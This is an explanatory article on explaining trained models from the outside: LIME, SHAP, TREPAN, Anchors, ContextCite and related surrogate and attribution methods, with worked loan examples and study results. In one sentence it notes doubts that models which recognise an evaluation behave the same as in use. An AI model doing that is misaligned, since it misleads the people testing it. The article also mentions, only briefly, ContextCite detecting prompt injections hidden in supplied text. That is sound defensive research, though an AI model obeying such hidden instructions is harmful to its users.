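# Post-hoc explanation of AI models from the outside: surrogate models and feature visualisation

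## What it means to explain a trained model from the outside

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient record or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label, a probability or more text. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, the output depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Developers don't set the weights by hand. They choose a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Someone can read every weight in a trained network and still not know why it labelled a particular photograph a dog.

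A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, produced after training and without changing the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that explanations are needed in addition to accuracy figures when the score that training optimises does not match the consequences of using the model in the world. One of its examples is a model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

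### Readable models and closed ones

Lipton divides the field into research on transparency, which addresses "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws the same distinction between how a model functions and how it behaved.

Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has its own plain meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee is known for deep networks.

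Some researchers would rather build transparency in from the start. People can read the reasoning of an inherently interpretable model directly, with no second model to explain it. Short rule lists and small decision trees are the usual candidates. The label deserves some caution, though. A linear model with thousands of features is too large to read usefully, and Lipton points out that even a single weight can mislead, because the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Researchers had described attention, a mechanism by which language networks give some words more weight than others, as inherently interpretable until later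 experiments cast doubt on it.

Post-hoc explanation describes a model without reading it directly. Its forms include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, accounts of single predictions, and similar past cases. Lipton sees a practical advantage in this approach, because developers can keep an opaque model and explain it afterwards with no loss of accuracy. Post-hoc explanation is also the only sort people give of themselves, since deciding and explaining the decision may be separate processes. These human explanations can mislead, as in Lipton's example of admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" and that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton also concedes that the division between post-hoc explanation and reading a model directly is not absolute, and feature visualisation is a good example of why.

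### Two families of method

Some post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex model's outputs and that people read as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the complex model's outputs on perturbations (altered copies) of one input. The linear model's weights serve as an attribution, a score for each part of the input that is meant to measure its contribution to the output. KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), runs a similar regression to estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's added effect over all orders in which features could be added.

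Such scores depend on choices that users rarely see. One is the baseline, the reference input or distribution used to represent a feature's absence. Replacing part of a photograph with a grey patch can give that part a different score than replacing it with a blurred patch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

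In feature visualisation, the investigator picks one unit of the network and searches for an input that makes it as large as possible. A unit is a single number that the network computes, such as the score for "dog" or the activation of one neuron. Most of this work concerns images, so the result is usually an image, which is supposed to show what the unit responds to. A related method that takes less computation is to look for dataset examples, which are real inputs from some collection that activate the unit strongly.

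Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked on both sides of this divide in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They generated an image that maximised the score of a class, with no particular photograph in view. They also computed saliency maps, which rank the pixels of one given photograph by their influence on a class score. Near a photograph $I_0$ they approximated the score $S_c$ by a linear function:

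$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The size of each entry of $w$ gives the importance of a pixel. This is also a linear approximation of the network, but it is found by differentiation rather than by fitting to samples.

The distinction between local and global explanations applies to every method here. A local explanation, such as a saliency map, describes the model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation, such as a class image, describes its behaviour over all inputs. Why a bank's model refused a particular applicant is a local question, and whether the model relies on postcode in general is a global one. The answers can differ because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, features that matter globally may not matter near a given case, and vice versa. A surrogate that matched the model everywhere would also match it near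 each input, but for complex models nobody has a reliable way to make one that people can still read.

### Matching the outputs, reflecting the reasoning, sounding right

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. It can differ from one set to another. A surrogate could agree with a medical model on nearly all adult patients but disagree with it on most children.

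An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse these two properties. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give in that situation.

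An explanation can be useful without accurately describing how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for a prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could recognise wrong predictions from the highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its output.

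Fidelity, or how closely a surrogate's predictions match the model's, is easier to measure than faithfulness, or how accurately the surrogate reflects the model's reasoning. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is false in general. One program can test whether a whole number is even by checking its last digit, and another by dividing by two and looking for a remainder, and they will agree on every number. Barez and colleagues point out that when two neural networks behave identically, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. This difference would never affect the outputs if the networks agreed on every possible input, but in practice they have been compared only on the inputs someone tried, and a shortcut can fail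 on the rest. A surrogate that contradicts the model on some input is therefore a bad account of the model there, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a surrogate is faithful.

The literature's vocabulary makes this worse. Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when it corresponds to how the model behaves near an input, which is fidelity in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. No explanation simpler than the model can be perfectly faithful, because an approximation loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of inputs.

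### What each method needs

Methods also differ in how much of the model an investigator must be able to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from security and software testing. An investigator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. One with white-box access can also read the weights, the activations (the numbers that internal parts compute for a given input) and the gradients (how fast one number changes as another changes slightly). Grey-box access is partial access between the two.

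Most outsiders cannot choose whether to explain a model from the outside. Third parties often get only black-box access to the most advanced systems, and only at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Without access to weights, gradients or activations, they cannot use methods that need them, but they can still use methods such as LIME and SHAP, as Harbison and Goel (2026) explain in *LEX-EC*, a study of how closed language models assign personality traits to authors.

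| Method | What the investigator needs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs only | How the output depends on parts of one input |
| Saliency map | Gradients | How the output changes near one input |
| Feature visualisation of a class score | Usually gradients | An input that the model scores very highly |
| Feature visualisation of a hidden neuron | Usually gradients; at least the neuron's activation | An input that strongly activates one internal part |
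| Mechanistic interpretability, which identifies and tests the internal parts that produce a behaviour | Weights and activations, and a way to alter them | The computation between input and output |

The border is less clear in the middle rows. Computing a saliency map normally requires white-box access, but the slope of an output with respect to an input is a property of the function, regardless of how the network computes it. Two differently built networks whose class scores matched on every image would have the same saliency maps. An investigator who sees only numerical outputs could estimate the slope by repeatedly changing the input slightly and querying the model again. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that do this, though inefficiently, whereas white-box access would give the exact gradient.

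Whether feature visualisation explains a model purely from the outside depends on its target. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists possible targets that range from a single neuron, through a channel (one feature detector applied across the whole image) and an entire layer, to the score or probability of a class. Targeting a class score explains only the model's input and output, while targeting a hidden neuron also requires access to its inside, because someone has to locate that neuron and read its activation. Both uses produce an input, so they look more alike than they are.

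Researchers usually use gradients to search for inputs that strongly activate a unit, but gradients aren't essential. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, wanted to find the images that most excite neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, where gradients can't be computed. Their method, XDream, combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the images that score best. They tested it on artificial networks, treating architecture and weights as unknown. For one unit in a network's output layer, 500 generations of 20 images each produced a picture with an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million real photographs. The search needed only the unit's score for each of its 10,000 images. Black-box access is therefore enough for an output unit if the system reveals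 its score, but studying a hidden neuron still requires a way to read its activation from inside the network.

### The trade

Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can explain many kinds of model. LIME works on a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), a neural network or a company's private system, because it makes no assumptions about how the model produces its outputs. It also takes little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbations, and that explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. The model's owner doesn't have to share its weights, either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests are easy to repeat and give evidence about the specific system that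 people will use. That argument is strong as long as the system behaves the same way under test as in use, which Barez and colleagues doubt for models that can recognise an evaluation.

Explaining a model from the outside leaves its mechanism uncertain, and the pneumonia model shows how that could matter. A hospital with only query access could take a hundred patient records, switch asthma from "no" to "yes" in each, and watch the predicted risk fall. That would be reason enough not to use the model for triage. But if the model had learned an internal signal for patients whom doctors treat aggressively, other conditions would trigger the same drop in risk, and the hospital would discover them only by thinking to test them. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system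 without further assumptions.

Barez and colleagues favour looking inside models, but they say it requires computing power, researchers' time and slow, complicated experiments, and they warn that the resulting explanations are often incomplete. A hospital or regulator might reasonably prefer a quick answer about how a model behaves to a slow, partial one about how it works inside.

Researchers hold three views of what an explanation of a trained model should do. The first is that it should imitate the model with something simple enough to read, the second that it should show the inputs the model responds to most strongly, and the third that it must describe the computation itself.

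## The case for a simple stand-in model

A doctor with a diagnostic model has to decide whether to act on each prediction, and the hospital has to decide whether to use the model at all. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help with both decisions. They argue that people who know nothing about machine learning often know a lot about the subject, and can apply that knowledge once they see what a prediction depends on. Suppose a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and a lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can tell whether those reasons make sense. If the explanation lists the patient's ID number, the doctor can tell that something has gone wrong. In a real case from earlier research, the ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. An accuracy test would have missed the problem because the validation data contained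 the same correlation.

On this view, an explanation has to be short enough to read and accurate near the prediction in question, but it doesn't have to match the model on every input.

The same stand-in method can also explain any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue against restricting developers to models that people can read directly. They say no short list of rules could accurately judge the sentiment of a sentence, because the vocabulary is too large and words change each other's meaning. A readable model also limits its users to one kind of explanation, even though users differ in how much detail they will tolerate. They cite a report of one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

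If the explanation is separate from the model, a bank can give its loan officers a short list of reasons and its auditors a long one. The bank can also replace a random forest with a neural network without retraining anyone to read the explanations, and it can compare the two models in the same terms. The explanation can use different features from the model. For example, many text models work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, but a surrogate can explain their predictions in terms of the words themselves.

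Advocates also acknowledge that a stand-in model isn't always the best choice. Law or ethics may require an exact explanation, which an approximation can't provide. A readable model with a few well-chosen features is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one, and may then be the better choice. It is also easier to build users' corrections into a model whose parts they can access.

### A tree trained on a network's answers

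The idea of using a simple stand-in model is twenty years older than LIME. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree as a global surrogate for a neural network.

An ordinary tree-building algorithm takes labelled examples and repeatedly splits them with whichever question best separates the classes. TREPAN does the same, but it replaces the true labels with the network's output, so the tree learns to predict that output. An ordinary algorithm has fewer examples left after each split, so it has little data for choosing the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 examples before every split. TREPAN generates an example by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's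 distribution in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to that point in the tree.

TREPAN expands the tree where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. It scores each node $n$ by

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that 40% of examples reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. It takes priority over a node that 5% reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. The questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", so that one split does the work of several. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions to keep it readable.

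They compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
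| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees that TREPAN built to imitate a network were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer questions, averaging 10 on the protein-coding task compared with 155 for C4.5, though the questions were longer.

The fidelity figures are less reassuring. At 85.7%, the tree contradicted the network on about one promoter example in seven. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real examples that they had held back, and gave no figure for made-up ones. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so its made-up examples can combine values that rarely occur together. Craven and Shavlik also counted the questions and symbols in the trees, but did not test whether people understood them.

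These tasks had between 13 and 64 features, while a photograph has many thousands of pixels. A readable global surrogate is hard to build for complex models, so Ribeiro and colleagues prefer to explain one prediction at a time. It's easy to explain why a model rates the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, even if nobody could summarise how the model handles sentiment in general.

### Imitating one prediction

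LIME first describes the input using features that a person can understand. These are words for a sentence and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for a photograph. Each feature is 1 if the word or patch is present and 0 if it is absent.

LIME then makes perturbations by switching off random subsets of the readable features. It turns each set of remaining features back into an input the model can process, such as a sentence with some words missing or a photograph with some patches greyed out, and records the model's output.

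Perturbations that stay close to the original input count for more. LIME gives each one a proximity weight and looks for the simple model that best fits the weighted results:

$$\min_{g \in G}\ \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$, and $\pi_x$ is the proximity weight. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate fits, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated it is. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear surrogates and a weighted squared error:

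$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z'$ is a pattern of switches, and $z$ is the altered input it stands for. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, $\Omega$ rules out any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those features. The user sees up to $K$ words or patches and a weight for each.

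Ribeiro and colleagues point out two ways this can fail. First, the readable features may be unable to represent what the model relies on. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Second, the model may be so far from linear, even near one input, that no linear surrogate fits. LIME can at least detect the second failure by measuring how well the surrogate matches the model's outputs on the perturbed inputs, and it can report that fit with the explanation.

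Each part of this recipe can be changed. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) describes LIME as one member of a family of methods in which the readable features, the sampling and the simple model are separate choices. Replacing the linear model with a small decision tree, for example, would produce conditions instead of weights. Other researchers have worked on the perturbations, since deleting words leaves broken text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent wording, and reports that this raised ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups, by 34 to 135% over standard LIME.

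### A loan application

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 0.90, and the bank wants to know how much the applicant's income and debt contributed. Each of these two features can be switched on or off, which gives only four combinations, so LIME can try them all.

To switch amounts such as income and debt on and off, LIME usually divides them into bands, as Sokol and colleagues describe. The income switch is on if the altered copy's income falls in the applicant's band and off otherwise. The model takes an actual figure as input, so LIME draws one at random from within the band. Two runs on the same applicant can therefore give different explanations. The example leaves out this randomness and treats each score as fixed.

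If $D^2$ is the number of features that LIME switches off and $\sigma^2$ is about 1.44, the formula above halves the proximity weight for each feature switched off.

| Features kept | Model's score | Proximity weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.90 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.167 |

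The linear surrogate with the smallest weighted error is

$$g = 0.167 + 0.40 \times \text{income} + 0.30 \times \text{debt}$$

so LIME would report 0.40 for income and 0.30 for debt. These numbers are compromises. Switching income on raises the model's score by 0.50 if debt is already on (from 0.40 to 0.90), but by only 0.20 if debt is off (from 0.30 to 0.50). A linear surrogate has room for just one number. The comparison with debt switched on is closer to the real applicant and counts twice as much, which gives

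$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.50 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.20 = 0.40$$

The same calculation for debt combines 0.40 and 0.10 to give 0.30. If all four patterns had counted equally, the weights would have been 0.35 and 0.25, giving a different explanation of the same bank model.

The surrogate's error is only 0.033 near the applicant, but when both features are off, it gives 0.167 instead of 0.30. LIME is meant to fit distant cases less closely, so it gives this one the smallest weight. A stricter limit on length would make the fit worse. If $K$ were 1, LIME would keep only income, still at 0.40, and the weighted squared error would rise from 0.010 to 0.055.

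The weights are also easy to misread. The 0.40 for income measures the difference between being in the applicant's income band and being outside it, not the effect of earning an extra £1,000 a year.

### Testing LIME on models and people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people can read, so they could check its explanations against the words the models used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to judge book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations, also of up to ten words, recovered over 90% of the words the models used. A simpler procedure that removed words one at a time did badly on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

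This is better evidence than a good match between outputs, because the researchers knew which words each model relied on. But it covers only simple models, which LIME's users don't need help with, and the researchers checked only whether the right words appeared, not their weights.

A second set of experiments used posts from internet discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. One classifier classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, then collected 819 web pages for each class to test both classifiers on new material.

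| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did little better than chance on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of both classifiers' predictions to people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw six explained posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and were good at identifying the better classifier.

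People chose better when submodular pick, a companion procedure to LIME, selected the posts they saw than when the posts were random. Submodular pick chooses predictions whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. It adds one prediction at a time, choosing whichever most increases the coverage. The simpler word-removal procedure also helped people, though less than LIME did, so part of the benefit came from having any explanation at all.

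Other recruits improved the original classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people did the first round, and after each round the researchers retrained the classifier and showed new explanations to new people. Three rounds took under 11 minutes of work along each path, and the resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which none of the recruits knew existed.

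In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the ten were mistakes, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

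| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment's design favoured LIME. The flaw was confined to one part of the picture, where superpixels could pick it out, and it was easy to name. The students also saw the photographs twice, and there was no comparison group that saw them twice without explanations. Later user studies have tested explanations under harder conditions.

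### If-then rules

LIME's weights don't come with a statement of where they apply. In "This movie is not bad", a model's positive verdict may lead LIME to give "not" a positive weight. Someone who takes that weight to another sentence, such as "This movie is not very good", will guess wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with rules to deal with this. An anchor is a set of conditions that nearly guarantees the model's prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the input. If the sentence contains "not" and "bad", for instance, the model predicts a positive sentiment. Formally, a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ is an anchor if

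$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\bigr] \geq \tau$$

This means that when the algorithm keeps the parts named in $A$ and perturbs the others, the prediction stays the same in at least a fraction $\tau$ of cases, with $\tau$ set at 0.95. The algorithm builds rules one condition at a time, queries the model until it can estimate each rule's precision with enough confidence, and gives priority to rules that cover more inputs.

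In the loan example, suppose the bank approves any score of 0.45 or more. Income is then an anchor on its own, because the score is 0.90 if debt is kept and 0.50 if it is removed, and both are high enough for approval. Debt is not an anchor on its own, because the score without income is 0.40. If the bank required 0.60, the anchor would need both income and debt. On real lending data, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, for which the model predicted a bad loan.

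In a study with 26 students, people who had seen one anchor rule for an income-prediction model were right every time they chose to predict its output, compared with 68.3% of the time after one LIME explanation. They also made predictions less often, in 43.1% of cases compared with 89.2% after LIME. Much of the gain in accuracy came from people knowing when the explanation didn't apply. Anchors become less useful near the boundary between two predictions, where almost any change to the input reverses the prediction. One anchor for such a case had nine conditions, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more informative there.

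### Stand-ins for language models

Language models often answer questions using supplied text, such as news articles, which is called the context. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used a linear surrogate to find the parts of the context that led a model to write a particular statement. These parts don't necessarily support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence is the cause even though nothing in the context supports what the model wrote.

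ContextCite follows LIME's recipe with some changes. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes random subsets of them. It doesn't generate a new response each time. It keeps the original response $R$ and computes how probable that response would be with the reduced context:

$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

Here $C$ is the context, $Q$ is the question and $v$ is the pattern of switches. The surrogate predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, because a linear model's predictions can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of probabilities. The method samples every subset of sentences with equal probability and uses no proximity weights. Lasso then keeps the few sentences that matter.

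The method needs relatively few model runs because it assumes that few sentences matter. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate with only 32 versions of the context, each with some sentences randomly removed. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. That approach can also miss a fact that appears twice, because one copy always remains, whereas random removal sometimes takes out both.

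Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering, with open models that are now old. They removed the highest-scoring sentences to see how far the probability of the response fell, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 reduced contexts, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. It predicted the effect of removals less well when the sources were single words. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do, which a linear surrogate can't represent.

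A model was better at checking its own answers when it had only the top-scoring sentences to check against. ContextCite could also find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the context to take over the response. The paper's headline figure is that the injected text had the top score in more than 95% of cases, but its detailed results range from 85% for one attack on the Phi-3-mini model to about 99% on Llama-3-8B.

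Researchers still build on the method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applied the same approach to single tokens (words or pieces of words). *Tokengeist* (2026) used ContextCite to trace influence through the conversations of AI agents, running the model over the conversation 64 times for each statement. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage with a provable guarantee.

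ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an energy-based surrogate for such services. An energy-based model assigns a pair of texts a single number, called its energy, which is lower when the texts belong together. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to one over all possible replies, so they are practical to compute for long texts.

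The researchers collect prompts and the language model's replies, then train the surrogate to give these real pairs lower energy than false ones. Some false pairs combine a prompt with a reply from a person or another model, which trains the surrogate to recognise the language model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a reply to a different prompt, which trains it to recognise which parts of a reply depend on which parts of a prompt. Rezaee and colleagues tested the surrogate on 500 cases, written by another language model, in which it had to tell the true source of a sentence from a distractor on the same topic. A surrogate trained only on the first kind of false pair was right 57.2% of the time, close to chance, while one trained on both kinds was right 95.4% of the time.

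A smaller network, the interpreter, then learns to pick out the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the reply. It is trained to select a few sentences that together have low energy with the reply sentence, while those left out have high energy. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, and the interpreter needs none after that. A text-only version of LIME used 1,000 queries for a typical prompt, so the interpreter needs fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 such prompts.

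It was not more accurate. Rezaee and colleagues had language models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then prompted the models again, once with only the sentences that a method had selected and once with all the others, and measured how much of the original statement survived each time. A larger gap between the two means a better selection. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Does the new text imply the statement? | Similarity of meaning | Probability of the statement |
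|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in prompt and reply | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did better than the interpreter on all three measures, but the difference is small on the first, which Rezaee and colleagues regard as the most reliable. They say the other two favour methods that select sentences with the same wording as the reply. Simple word matching also beat the interpreter on those two, which is unsurprising because the reply in this task mostly restates the facts.

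The two surrogates also learn from different evidence. LIME changes the prompt and records how the reply changes. The energy-based surrogate learns mostly from which prompts and replies occur together, and its designers describe its attributions as observational rather than causal. This makes its less obvious results hard to judge. For example, someone asked a model why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and added "Explain like I'm five". The reply referred to a box of cookies. For one sentence of that reply, the interpreter gave 0.82 of the credit to "Explain like I'm five" and 0.18 to the question. An OpenAI model that rated the same prompt gave 0.70 to the question and nothing to "Explain like I'm five", which is also plausible.

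Researchers can also use an open language model as the stand-in for a closed one, without training a new model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested pairs of models on yes-or-no questions and found that the two models in a pair agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers.

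## The case for dividing a prediction among its inputs

Counting every pattern of switches equally would change LIME's loan scores from 0.40 for income and 0.30 for debt to 0.35 and 0.25. LIME's weighting is reasonable, but a user who prefers the other pair of numbers has no principle to appeal to. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee offered one in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus a score for each feature that is present:

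$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's score. Lundberg and Lee argue that if an explanation must take this form, only one set of scores satisfies a few fairness conditions. These scores are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game.

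### The fairness conditions

The first condition, local accuracy, is that the starting value and the scores must add up to the model's output. LIME violates it in the loan example, where its numbers add up to 0.867 but the bank's model gave 0.90. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's, whatever other features are present, its score must not be lower for the first model.

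Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had also required symmetry, which means that two features that always add the same amount must get the same score. They dropped it a year later because they thought consistency implied it. This was a mistake, as van Batenburg showed in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. A rule could always remove feature A first and feature B second, and credit each with the resulting drop. A would get 2 and B would get 1, although the two are interchangeable. The rule satisfies the other three conditions, so symmetry has to be a condition in its own right. With it restored, and some definitions tightened, van Batenburg proves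 that the Shapley value is the only answer:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order.

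The loan example has only two orders. Income adds 0.20 when it comes first (raising the score from 0.30 to 0.50) and 0.50 when it comes second (from 0.40 to 0.90), an average of 0.35. Debt adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, an average of 0.25. The two averages sum to 0.60, which is the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

The same numbers show why fairness conditions can leave only one answer. Shapley's original proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, used additivity instead of consistency. Additivity requires that if a game is the sum of simpler games, a player's share is the sum of their shares in those games. The 0.60 splits into 0.20 that income brings alone, 0.10 that debt brings alone, and 0.30 that appears only when both are present. The first two amounts clearly go to income and debt respectively. Symmetry requires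 an equal split of the third, so each feature gets another 0.15, which again gives income 0.35 and debt 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share this idea of fairness. In one story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns a dollar for each correct answer of its best member. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men split the first $4 because either could have earned it, and the first man gets the fifth dollar because only he could have earned it. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave answers much closer to the Shapley values than to the other methods' scores.

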